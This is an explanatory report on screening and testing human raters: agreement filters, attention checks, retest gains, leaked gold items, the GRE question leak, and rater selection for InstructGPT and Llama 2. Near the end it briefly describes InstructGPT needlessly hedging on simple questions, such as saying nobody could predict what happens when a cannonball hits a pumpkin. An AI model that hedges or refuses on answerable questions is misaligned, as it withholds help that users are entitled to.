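| Group | Raters recruited | Raters removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
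| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

These numbers do not show that the filter targeted racial minorities. The difference between Black and white raters is about one person, and no Latine rater was removed. The gap between men and women is larger, but it could be partly chance, because few raters were removed and the group can be divided in several ways. The filter relied on speed and repetition, not disagreement, so it does not directly test the perspectivist objection. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

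Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters that rely on raters' answers. They used the DICES ratings and a survey of 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their work. The people who collected the data had already identified 15% of the DICES raters and 19% of the survey respondents as spammers, people who answered without doing the task properly. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE, by average kappa and by CrowdTruth, a method from Aroyo and Welty that scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked people and compared the results with the list of spammers.

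The filters worked best when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Beyond about 5%, the filters increasingly removed honest people who disagreed with the others, and the average answers moved away from those of the honest group. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest, even though it is designed to allow for ambiguity.

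The filters did well against simulated spammers who answered at random but generally badly against those who always gave the most common answer, because such spammers can agree with other raters more often than sincere raters do. Suppose 60% of people call each doubtful reply safe. Someone who always says "safe" will agree with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. A sincere rater who says "safe" to 60% of these replies, independently of the other raters, will agree only 52% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for both, so it does not separate them either.

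Most real spammers in the two datasets were hard to distinguish from honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. This finding is partly circular for DICES, because raters could be classed as spammers for giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, so the 5% limit is a rough guide. The evidence that agreement filters can remove honest dissenters is stronger, because it appears in both datasets and follows from how the filters work.

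It is less clear how closely dissent follows demographic lines. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a separate model to each demographic group's safety labels and compared it with a model of the majority vote. Most groups had rules that flagged as unsafe some items the majority had called safe. A system trained only on the majority's labels would not reflect these objections.

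*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that demographic groups followed similar patterns whether or not an image showed an aspect of their own identity. It also points out that safety tasks seldom tell raters whether to consider harm to themselves or to others. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in values may therefore come from an unclear question. A balanced panel would not fix that, and it could still miss important views.

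### Testing raters without removing dissenters

Whether a rater who disagrees with the others is wrong depends partly on what the company asked for. If it wants raters to apply a written policy, a rater who applies their own standard is making a mistake, however sincere they are. If it wants to know what the public finds offensive, the same answer is valid data. The company has to decide which it wants before it can choose a fair test.

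Some questions in opinion tasks still have plainly wrong answers. Jin and colleagues call these questions partially subjective. People can reasonably disagree about whether a person in a photograph is wearing fashionable clothes, but if the photograph shows no person, "yes" is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend that any filter based on raters' answers also use unambiguous test questions and data such as time spent. For a safety task, an employer could test raters with one reply that gives detailed instructions for poisoning someone and another that gives an ordinary soup recipe. The DICES results are a reason to check these items with a varied group first, because experts may think an answer is clearer than the public does.

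An employer can use clear items to check that a rater is paying attention, but they are little help in checking how carefully the rater judges doubtful ones. To check that, the employer can repeat some doubtful items later and see whether the rater gives the same answers. Retesting cannot detect severity, which is an advantage here because a rater with an unusual but stable opinion passes. The table compares three raters on a task with two labels, where half the clear items are safe and half are unsafe.

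| Rater | Matches the majority on doubtful items | Repeats own answers | Right on clear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | Seldom | Usually | Nearly always |
| Always gives the most common answer | Always | Always | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Filtering raters by agreement would remove the dissenter first and keep the rater who never reads anything. Repeated items catch the guesser, and clear items catch both the guesser and the rater who never reads. If the employer repeats 20 doubtful items and requires 15 matching answers, a guesser has a 2% chance of passing, while someone who repeats their own judgement 90% of the time has a 99% chance. The repeats must be far enough apart that raters do not remember their first answers, and a rater who changes their mind after thinking about a hard case will lose marks.

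## Attention checks in online surveys, 2009 to 2022

Most survey questions have no right answer, so psychologists and pollsters use attention checks instead of gold items to find out who is answering carelessly. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the best-known kind in *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009). The respondent sees what looks like an ordinary question about sports, with a list of sports and a button to continue. The paragraph above the list includes an instruction to ignore both and click on the title. Anyone who picks a sport or presses the button fails.

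The researchers wanted to detect satisficing, or saving effort by giving the first acceptable answer that comes to mind. They began with a paper version of the check. Among students considering a major or minor in psychology, whom the researchers expected to be motivated, 17.5% failed. Among other students and visiting school pupils, 28.7% failed. The failure rate was 14.0% among similar students who filled in the survey under supervision.

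### Removing people who fail

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether the check could increase statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. They repeated two well-known experiments with 213 people at New York University, 46% of whom failed the check. In one, participants said how much they would pay for a can of soda from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more at the resort, but the two versions of the question differ by only a few words, which someone skimming could easily miss.

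| Result of the check | Average price, resort | Average price, store | Variance of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | $3.04 | $2.05 | 3.5 |
| Failed | $2.43 | $3.05 | 26.4 |

The difference between resort and store was not significant among all 213 people, but it was among the 115 who passed. The variances can be used to estimate how much exclusion can help. Suppose that people who read the question would pay $1 more at the resort, and that the wording has no effect on the others. With everyone included, the expected difference is 54 cents and its standard error is about 51 cents, so the experiment would detect the effect only about 18% of the time. With only those who passed, the expected difference is $1 and the standard error is 35 cents, so the experiment would detect the effect about 82% of the time, despite the smaller sample.

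Much of this gain probably came from removing a few people who typed very high prices. In the other experiment, participants answered on a nine-point scale, which limits how extreme an answer can be, and exclusion helped much less, lowering the *p*-value only from 0.10 to 0.06. In both experiments, people who passed did not respond significantly more strongly to the wording than people who failed.

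Oppenheimer and colleagues then tried sending people back to the check instead of removing them. Of 144 new participants, 50 failed at first and had to repeat the check until they passed, which took one of them five attempts. These 50 then offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. This suggests that people who fail are often able to answer properly but haven't read the question. The researchers recommended this approach where possible because it keeps the whole sample.

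### The main kinds of check

*Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct measures of attention, which are special questions, from indirect measures such as response time. The table gives an invented example of each main kind for people who rate chatbot replies.

| Kind of check | Example | How a careless rater can pass | How an attentive rater can fail |
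|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "Choose 'slightly harmful' for this item." | By luck | By misclicking |
| Bogus item | "I have read every book ever printed." | By always choosing "disagree" | By treating it as a joke |
| Repeated item | The same reply appears on pages 2 and 9. | By giving every reply the same rating | By changing their mind |
| Comprehension question | "Do the instructions count a rude joke as harmful?" | By guessing | By misunderstanding unclear instructions |
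| Response time | The firm flags anyone who rates a 500-word reply within five seconds. | By leaving the page open | By recognising a reply they have already read |

An instructional manipulation check is an instructed response hidden in a longer text. Someone who answers at random on a seven-point scale has a 14.29% chance of passing a single instructed item, as *The Conscientious Responders Scale* notes. That scale uses five such items, and if a researcher requires three correct answers, a random responder passes 2.3% of the time. An attentive person who slips on one item in 20 would almost never fail under this rule, but would fail 23% of the time if the researcher required all five.

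Bogus items cause a different problem, because people may have sensible reasons for a "wrong" answer. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked participants to think aloud while answering items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would count as careless, much more often for some items than for others. CloudResearch's *Examples of Good (and Bad) Attention Check Questions in Surveys* suggests that someone might agree with the leprechaun item because they are paid every two weeks. An employer can find items with this problem by asking a few careful people to explain their answers before using the check to reject anyone.

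### What the checks measure

People who fail one attention check often pass others, so the checks don't all measure the same general attentiveness. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (Curran, 2016) explains that scores from different methods can correlate positively, negatively or not at all. For example, a person who chooses "agree" for every item will look careless to a researcher who counts identical answers in a row, but perfectly consistent to one who repeats items to see whether the answers match.

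Meade and Craig (2012) found two patterns of careless answering, random and nonrandom, which require different methods to detect. They identified about 10% to 12% of undergraduates as careless in a long survey. Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of data collected online*, combined several measures and found some form of carelessness in 45.9% of 394 people recruited through Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower). They also cite a 2017 study by Peer and colleagues on the same platform, in which 27% of participants passed every attention check and about 18% failed every one. The remaining 55% passed some checks and failed others, so whether they counted as careless would have depended on which check a researcher used.

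The failure rate also depends on how hard the check is. Oppenheimer and colleagues tried a much shorter version, a two-sentence instruction to click on a blue dot instead of a rating scale. About 7% of more than 1,000 students failed it, compared with 46% for the longer check in the soda experiment. A failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how careless a group is.

Passing an attention check can depend on education and language as well as effort. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances reported in 2014 that the chance of passing varied with education and other traits. In a 2013 study by Goodman, Cryder and Cheema, 71% of native English speakers passed an instructional manipulation check in English, but only 29% of other participants did. An employer who hires raters in several countries could easily mistake slow or difficult reading for carelessness.

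### Why experienced workers do better than students

In 2014, Klein and colleagues gave the same attention check to anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk and to supervised students at 19 North American colleges. The workers' pass rate was 94%, significantly higher than the students' rate at 15 of the colleges. Many researchers had expected the workers to be less attentive than students.

This may be because the workers read more carefully, since requesters sometimes refuse to pay people who fail, or because they have seen so many of these checks that they recognise the trick. Mind Hacks' *Are online experiment participants paying attention?* (2015) raised the second possibility, pointing out that a fairly small pool of people takes many of the experiments on Mechanical Turk.

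Three online experiments in 2013 and 2014 tested these explanations by making the check progressively less familiar. None of the participants had a supervisor.

| Check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known version about sports | 95% | 39% |
| New topic, similar layout | 96% | 26% |
| New layout, with the instruction in a short introduction | 25.5% | 2.2% |

The third check had neither the long paragraph nor the text box that experienced workers might look for. The workers' pass rate fell by 70 percentage points, so they may have been relying on those clues. But the new check was also harder for students, and the workers still did better. In the same experiment, naming a resort rather than a grocery store changed the workers' soda prices more than the students', which suggests that more of the workers had read the question properly.

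Both explanations are probably partly right. The workers seem to have been more attentive, but their 95% pass rate on the familiar check exaggerates how carefully they read everything else. The comparison also covered only workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, so it doesn't show that new or less successful workers read more carefully than students.

### The dispute over exclusion

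By 2019, removing respondents who failed attention checks was common in some fields. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, found that 42% of that year's articles in a leading social psychology journal had done so. The practice was less common across psychology. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* found that 55% of 3,298 articles from 2022 based on online surveys reported no check of data quality.

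The argument for exclusion is that careless answers add noise and can hide a real effect, as in the soda experiment. *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* (2024) reports that three earlier laboratory results reappeared among attentive online participants but not inattentive ones. Brühlmann and colleagues also found a larger effect in their experiment after excluding careless participants.

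Lundmark and colleagues had far more data and found only a small benefit. They analysed 66 data collections from 2015 to 2019, with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom failed the attention check. Excluding them raised the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of statistically significant effects stayed at 57, because two became significant and two stopped being so. Those who failed had still paid some attention, since in 22 of the 66 collections they alone showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

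The unchanged number isn't surprising, because removing 40% of a sample increases the standard error by about 29% if the remaining answers are just as variable. That more than cancels a 20% increase in the effect. Exclusion improves power only if the people removed give much noisier answers than the rest or hardly respond to the treatment, as seems to have happened with the soda prices. *Attention by design* (2017) found that checks removed an even larger share of participants in some samples, upwards of 70%.

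The kind of check mattered too. People who passed manipulation checks (in these studies, questions about what they had just read) showed clearly larger effects than people who failed. The difference was half as large for plain instructed responses. There was no difference for instructions hidden in a paragraph, the kind closest to Oppenheimer and colleagues' original. The checks were used in different experiments, which may explain part of this pattern, but the pattern is a good reason to ask about the material that matters instead of using an unrelated check.

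Excluding people who fail a check can also change the makeup of the sample. Suppose 40% of a panel are graduates, and 80% of graduates pass a check but only 50% of other people do. Graduates then make up 52% of those who remain. If 30% of graduates and 50% of the others find a chatbot's reply offensive, the true figure for the panel is 42%, but the estimate after exclusion is 40%. The researcher can correct this by giving the remaining non-graduates more weight, if they hold the same opinions as the non-graduates who failed.

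Excluding inattentive people can cause a more serious bias in experiments. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* shows that this can happen if the outcome affects attention, or if something else affects both. One example is an experiment testing a documentary intended to reduce meat consumption. Suppose people who love meat stop paying attention to the documentary, while similar people in the comparison group watch an unrelated film to the end. Exclusion then removes meat lovers from only one group, and the documentary will seem to work even if it persuaded nobody. The proposed remedy is to control statistically for whatever affects both attention and the outcome, but the researcher must have measured it.

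Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring attention before the experiment begins. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) proposes giving everyone a short passage similar to the experimental material, followed by questions about it. People who did well on these questions showed stronger effects in the experiments, and scores were only weakly related to politics or demographic group. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances recommended using several checks and reporting the results at different levels of attention, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on who is left out.

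An employer whose raters are supposed to represent the public should first try making those who fail an attention check reread the instructions, because excluding them could remove a larger share of some groups than of others.

### Whether a check changes later answers

An attention check may also make people more careful afterwards. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) gave participants a reasoning task either before or after an instructional manipulation check. Those who saw the check first did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer, and on probability problems. The researchers suggest that the check taught people to look for tricks.

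The effect does not seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. In *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) ran two experiments in which 816 workers answered 24 items about their behaviour at work. Neither instructed responses nor an instructional manipulation check significantly changed the average scores, and people showed signs of using the scale differently on only one item, in one experiment. Other researchers found that a check did not change the size of well-known effects of question wording and order.

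Kung and colleagues note that many of their items were simple and concrete, such as whether a person takes extra breaks. Looking for a subtle mistake in a fluent chatbot reply is more like the reasoning problems, so a visible check could improve a rater's work for a while. An employer who measured accuracy just after the check would probably overestimate the rater's usual accuracy.

### What a pass shows

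Passing an attention check is evidence that someone read that question, though AI systems can now pass these checks too. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the work. A rater who reads 70% of items and answers the others at random on a seven-point scale has a 74% chance of passing one instructed-response item, but only a 23% chance of passing all five if five are spread through the job.

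Passing an attention check is not evidence of skill, so the employer still needs gold items to find out whether a rater would notice an error such as a tenfold overdose.

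## How workers learn to pass the tests

A gold item about a tenfold overdose shows whether a grader checks doses, but only the first time the grader sees it. A grader who failed it last week, or heard the answer from a colleague, can get it right without checking anything. Their score then rises while the quality of their other work stays the same. This can happen without cheating, because people get better at a test just by retaking it.

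### Practice and coaching

Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 people who failed to get into an American law enforcement agency and applied again in a later year. The agency set the same verbal test every year from 1990 to 1993, with a pass mark of about 70%. Average scores rose by 0.34 standard deviations on the second attempt and by a total of 0.76 by the third, but the 137 people who tried a fourth time showed no significant further gain. If half of a group passed at first and scores were normally distributed, gains of this size would raise the pass rate to 63% on the second attempt and 78% on the third.

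Part of the rise probably happened without learning, because many of those who came back had scored badly, and a bad score is partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be higher. But a 1984 meta-analysis based almost entirely on students found a similar gain, 0.42 standard deviations, when people repeated an identical test, and a gain of 0.23 when the second test had different questions of the same kind. So perhaps half of the improvement came from having seen the particular questions. A larger 2007 meta-analysis, which Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) summarise, also found bigger gains with identical questions.

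People may score higher on a retake because they know the format, are less nervous, or have become better at the skill. Knowing the format makes the score less informative, while the other two can make it more accurate. In the agency's training academy, recruits who had needed more attempts did slightly better than others with similar test scores, by 0.86 points out of 100 for each extra attempt. Hausknecht and colleagues attribute this to persistence. Retakes do not seem to have let in worse recruits at that agency.

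Coaching has produced gains of a similar size or smaller. It raised scores by an average of 0.15 standard deviations on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and by 0.43 on other aptitude tests in the studies that Hausknecht and colleagues review. Coaching is useful to an employer when it teaches a skill that improves the later work as well as the test score, such as how to check a dose. A list of answers improves only the score.

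Retakes also give weak applicants more chances to pass by luck. On the ten-question test with a pass mark of seven, a grader who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. With three attempts, each on new questions, the chance of passing at least once is 76%, even if the grader learns nothing in between.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a firm draws each applicant's ten questions at random from a pool of *N*, and some applicants pass on everything they saw. The first leaked test reveals ten questions. Later ones reveal fewer new questions because of repeats. After *t* leaked tests, the expected share of the pool that has leaked is:

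share leaked = 1 − (1 − 10/*N*)^*t*

The table applies this to an applicant who has learned every leaked answer and is right 60% of the time on the other questions.

| Leaked tests | Pool of 100: share leaked | Applicant's expected score | Pool of 1,000: share leaked | Applicant's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 5% | 62% |
| 10 | 65% | 86% | 10% | 64% |
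| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 39% | 76% |

With the smaller pool and ten leaked tests, the score is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6, or 86%, and the applicant's chance of passing rises from 38% to about 96%. With the larger pool, the chance of passing rises only to 48%.

Strong applicants gain much less from the leak because they already knew most of the answers. Someone who normally gets 90% right would score about 97%, so the gap between strong and weak applicants would shrink from 30 percentage points to about ten. If half of the applicants were weak and everyone had the leaked answers, about 49% of those who passed would be weak, almost the same as if the firm hired at random. Without the leak, the figure would be 28%.

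These figures assume that people remember every question and answer, which exaggerates the damage. They also assume that the firm draws questions at random. Many computerised tests choose them in other ways, which can make a leak worse.

### The computerised GRE

In November 1993 ETS introduced a computerised version of the GRE. The paper version ran four times a year with new questions each time, while the computerised one ran almost every day and reused its questions. It was adaptive, meaning the computer chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers.

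In 1994, Kaplan, which sold preparation courses for the test, had 20 employees each take it once and try to remember as many questions as they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If the computer had drawn questions at random, each employee would have needed to remember only about 7% of the pool.

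Different candidates' tests overlapped heavily, according to court documents summarised in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. When tests overlap, a group of memorisers sees fewer different questions, but the ones it sees are those the next candidate is most likely to get. FairTest, a critic of ETS, also reports that ETS used a single pool of questions from the launch until September 1994, although two of its test developers had warned that people might combine what they remembered. Money was one reason for the small pools. The adaptive test cost roughly twice as much to give as the paper one, according to *The Test No One Needs* (1995), an opinion article in Education Week.

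ETS suspended the test for a week and sued Kaplan for copying its questions. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence that anyone's results were affected, and pointed out that Kaplan would earn less from a test that ran all year. But Cole later testified that one or two people with good memories could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage. Kaplan paid $150,000 to settle the case in 1998. According to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998), the judge accepted that some questions had come up often enough to allow cheating, a fault ETS had since corrected.

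Kaplan showed that candidates could easily cheat but did not show that many had. Other exams that reuse questions have since leaked, including some that certify penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission.

### Limits on exposure

ETS promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. The usual method, which Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, gives each question its own probability of being shown once the computer has chosen it. Suppose the computer would choose a question for half of all candidates, but the testers want at most 20% to see it. They set its probability at 0.4, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of candidates see it. When the computer skips a question, it moves on to another, which makes other questions more common, so the testers have to find the right probabilities by repeated simulation.

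An overall cap on the share of candidates who see a question can fail to protect the hardest questions. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, cites a simulation in which only 20% of all candidates saw a very difficult question, but nearly all of the ablest did, and any of them could have told the others about it. By 1999 ETS was using a separate cap for each ability level on the GRE.

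Adding questions helps less than the earlier table suggests if the computer keeps selecting the same ones. Wainer (2000) found in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* that, under the caps then in use, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. A firm that draws gold items at random avoids this problem.

The number of people who have seen a question is only a rough guide to whether it has leaked. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, notes that hundreds of thousands of candidates may see a question without harming it, while showing it once to the wrong person can ruin it. Testers therefore also look for questions that suddenly become easier. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, built a method that estimates when a leak began, so testers can review the scores given since then.

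Small leaks are hard to detect this way. Suppose 60% of applicants normally answer a question correctly, and a quarter of the latest 100 applicants have learned the answer. The expected share of correct answers rises to 70%, about two standard errors above normal. But if a firm checks 1,000 questions that have not leaked in the same way, about 20 will show a rise at least this large by chance. Applicants may also do better on a question because they have received better training.

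### What workers tell each other

Much of the talk among workers is about employers, though employers sometimes assume that workers are sharing answers. Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014), in *Being a turker*, studied a forum where Mechanical Turk workers discussed which employers and jobs were worth their time. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking A HIT*, analysed 437 comments from workers and found that having finished work rejected was a major risk. An employer may reject work because of unclear instructions or a technical error, and the worker can do little about it.

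Workers can also review requesters on a site called Turkopticon. *Operating an employer reputation system* describes a 2014 experiment in which requesters with good reviews paid about 40% more per hour in practice than those with neutral or bad ones, and attracted workers nearly twice as fast. Sharing such reviews protects workers and does not harm the tests.

Discussing what the instructions mean is usually legitimate too. If one grader explains to another that a rude joke counts as harmful, the second will grade every rude joke better, including those in ordinary work. But if the first grader says only that the answer to the test item about a parrot is "harmful", the second will do better only on that item. An employer can tell the two apart by asking whether the information would help with an item nobody has seen.

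A worker who warns others that a gold item has the wrong answer may save careful people from losing the job, but the warning also reveals the item. An employer can reduce the need for such warnings by handling complaints quickly and publishing explanations for everyone. This also helps keep forum members from settling on a wrong reading of the instructions.

### Effort only where it counts

If workers can tell which items are gold, they can take care over those and hurry through the rest. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time when trying and otherwise guesses between two labels. If the rater tries only on gold items, the gold score stays at 90% while accuracy on ordinary items falls to 50%. If the employer takes the majority answer from three such raters, accuracy on ordinary items is 97% when all three try, 90% when one guesses, and 50% when all three guess. Each rater's gold score is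 90% in all three cases.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) used logs from real jobs to simulate workers who collude. The simulated workers could stay above the usual 70% pass mark while spending between a fifth and a half of the normal time. The simulation assumed that every worker colluded. If only one in ten did, they would save almost no time.

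Real workers did not behave like the simulated ones. In a separate experiment with 244 workers, the researchers accurately told one group which items were gold. That group spent longer on the gold items than on the others, but was no less accurate on the others than workers who weren't told. It may even have been more accurate, perhaps because its members worried less about being caught. But the workers knew they were in an experiment and the job was short, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave over months of dull work.

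### Sold and borrowed accounts

Test results are recorded under an account, so if somebody else buys, rents or borrows the account, the results no longer describe the person doing the work.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in accounts on platforms that hire people to train AI systems, especially Outlier, which the data company Scale AI owns. Outlier pays people in Europe and the United States much more than people in poorer countries, so a European account is valuable. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then kept demanding more money and never handed over the account. Some owners keep their accounts and split the pay with the people who use them. A worker in Kenya said a Canadian owner gave him half. Delivery workers rent out accounts in a similar way, and Fortune (2025) found an Uber Eats account offered for as little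 as $65.

The investigation relies mainly on conversations with people who had reasons to exaggerate, so it shows that a market exists but not its size. Similar evidence comes from surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

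The person using a borrowed account may be good at the job, and sharing isn't always a criminal business. Family members sometimes take turns on one account. But the employer can no longer rely on the screening test result, because someone else may be doing the work. Gold items still measure whoever is working at the time, but the account's score combines everyone's answers. If two people share an account equally and one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, the account scores 80%, so the weaker one can stay indefinitely if the minimum is 70%. If the employer chose the account because it wanted opinions from Spain, no gold item will reveal that the answers come from somewhere else.

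### Defences and their costs

A larger pool of gold items is the most obvious defence, but it is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold items in one job from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to its cost.

Testers can also divide the questions into several pools and replace each one after a short time. One large testing programme did this every ten days. Rotation achieves little if leaks spread instantly. Suppose a firm has 1,000 questions, and 100 applicants, one from each group, leak their tests. If the firm uses all the questions as a single pool, the average applicant can learn 37% of them in advance. With ten pools of 100, each retired after ten leaks, the figure is 35%. Rotation helps mainly when leaks spread slowly, because many answers then reach other applicants only after the firm has retired the questions. Organised thieves can reduce that benefit by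 taking the test as soon as a new pool appears. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that theft did the most damage at that point.

Zara describes a national examination whose organisers found evidence that candidates used their first attempt to study the questions and only tried properly on the second. Organisers who allow retakes can remove this advantage by not repeating questions a candidate has already seen, provided they can recognise returning candidates.

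Programmatic gold, made by altering correct items, can supply new questions cheaply. The opposite approach is to publish the whole question bank. In a 1994 prediction recorded by Elon University, a critic named Katzman suggested that the GRE draw on a bank of 10,000 questions that ETS had already disclosed. Few people could memorise so many answers, and everyone would have the same access to them. A bank that large could also serve as training material for raters.

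Spot checks on finished work are the hardest test to prepare for. If an expert checks 20 ordinary answers and requires 14 to be right, a rater who guesses between two labels fails 94% of the time, regardless of their score on gold items. Someone who is right 90% of the time almost never fails. The main drawback of spot checks is the expert time they require. They also cannot show whether the account's owner, a friend or an AI system wrote the answers. Measuring how long people take requires less expert time, but it can penalise honest workers who are fast.

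Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that everyone must pass an identity check before starting work and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. An identity check at the start cannot show who uses the account a month later. Repeating the check would catch more borrowed accounts, but it would also be more intrusive for everyone and would more often delay honest workers who have problems with their documents.

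Higher pay may not reduce careless work. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. In the paper's own survey, 432 of 1,000 workers failed at least one of two simple checks, though the workers who left feedback were fairly satisfied with the pay. Gadiraju and colleagues stress that failing a check does not make someone malicious.

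Pay probably matters more for leaks and borrowed accounts. Smaller differences in pay between countries would make a foreign account less valuable, and workers who expect fair treatment have less reason to warn each other about the tests. Keeping workers longer also reduces how often gold items are shown. With a quiz of ten gold items and one more on each page, 100 workers who each complete ten pages see gold items 2,000 times. If 20 workers do the same 1,000 pages, the total falls to 1,200, although each worker needs 60 different gold items instead of 20.

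## Screening the people who rate chatbots, 2020 to 2026

A careless rater can do more damage to a chatbot than to most earlier crowdsourcing projects. A wrong label on a photograph spoils one item, but developers use ratings to train chatbots, so a habit that many raters share can affect every answer a chatbot gives.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second AI system that gives each answer a score, *r*. They adjusted the scores to fit the rankings, using this formula for the probability that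 a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged needlessly on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused such answers by telling raters to reward humility.

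### The entry tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI began to check raters closely after an earlier project went badly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) left most of the quality control to Scale AI. Raters picked the best of four summaries, and a researcher and a rater agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% if both had chosen at random. The raters liked the trained models' summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

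For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) first compared summaries themselves and then wrote instructions for raters. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the main work, they measured agreement using a shared pool that made up 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons, and they dismissed the weakest raters. They also included the same kind of comparison in most batches to check whether raters' preferences had changed over time.

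Raters and researchers then chose the same summary 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.54, compared with 0.17 in the 2019 project. Easier comparisons may explain part of the rise, and the later figure excludes cases where either person had no preference.

InstructGPT's raters had to judge a much wider range of requests, some about violence, sex or politics. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a four-part screening test. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer process at Meta.

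| Chatbot | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Flagged sensitive text, as the researchers had | About 75% agreement |
| InstructGPT | Ranked answers, as the researchers had | About 75% agreement |
| InstructGPT | Wrote answers to sensitive requests | About 6 out of 7 |
| InstructGPT | Listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech | None |
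| Llama 2 | Took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing | 90% on grammar, then an average of 4 on the rest |
| Llama 2 | Answered 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, with two written answers | 80% agreement, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
| Llama 2 | Graded and ranked answers in 31 questions | At least 27 matches with the team |
| Llama 2 | Wrote answers to at least six of 18 requests | An average above 4 |

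The InstructGPT pass marks were flexible, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. They wanted a team that could recognise many kinds of offensive speech but could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked about cultural groups.

InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different answers, so this does not show that screening reduced agreement. But OpenAI could evidently get this much agreement without a screening test. It had designed the test for other purposes, mainly to find people who noticed sensitive content and agreed with OpenAI's own labels.

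In the final evaluation of Llama 2, which covered about 4,000 requests, three raters compared each pair of answers. Their agreement score, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two chatbots were about equally good. These figures come from judgements of the finished chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how well the four entry tests worked.

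### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

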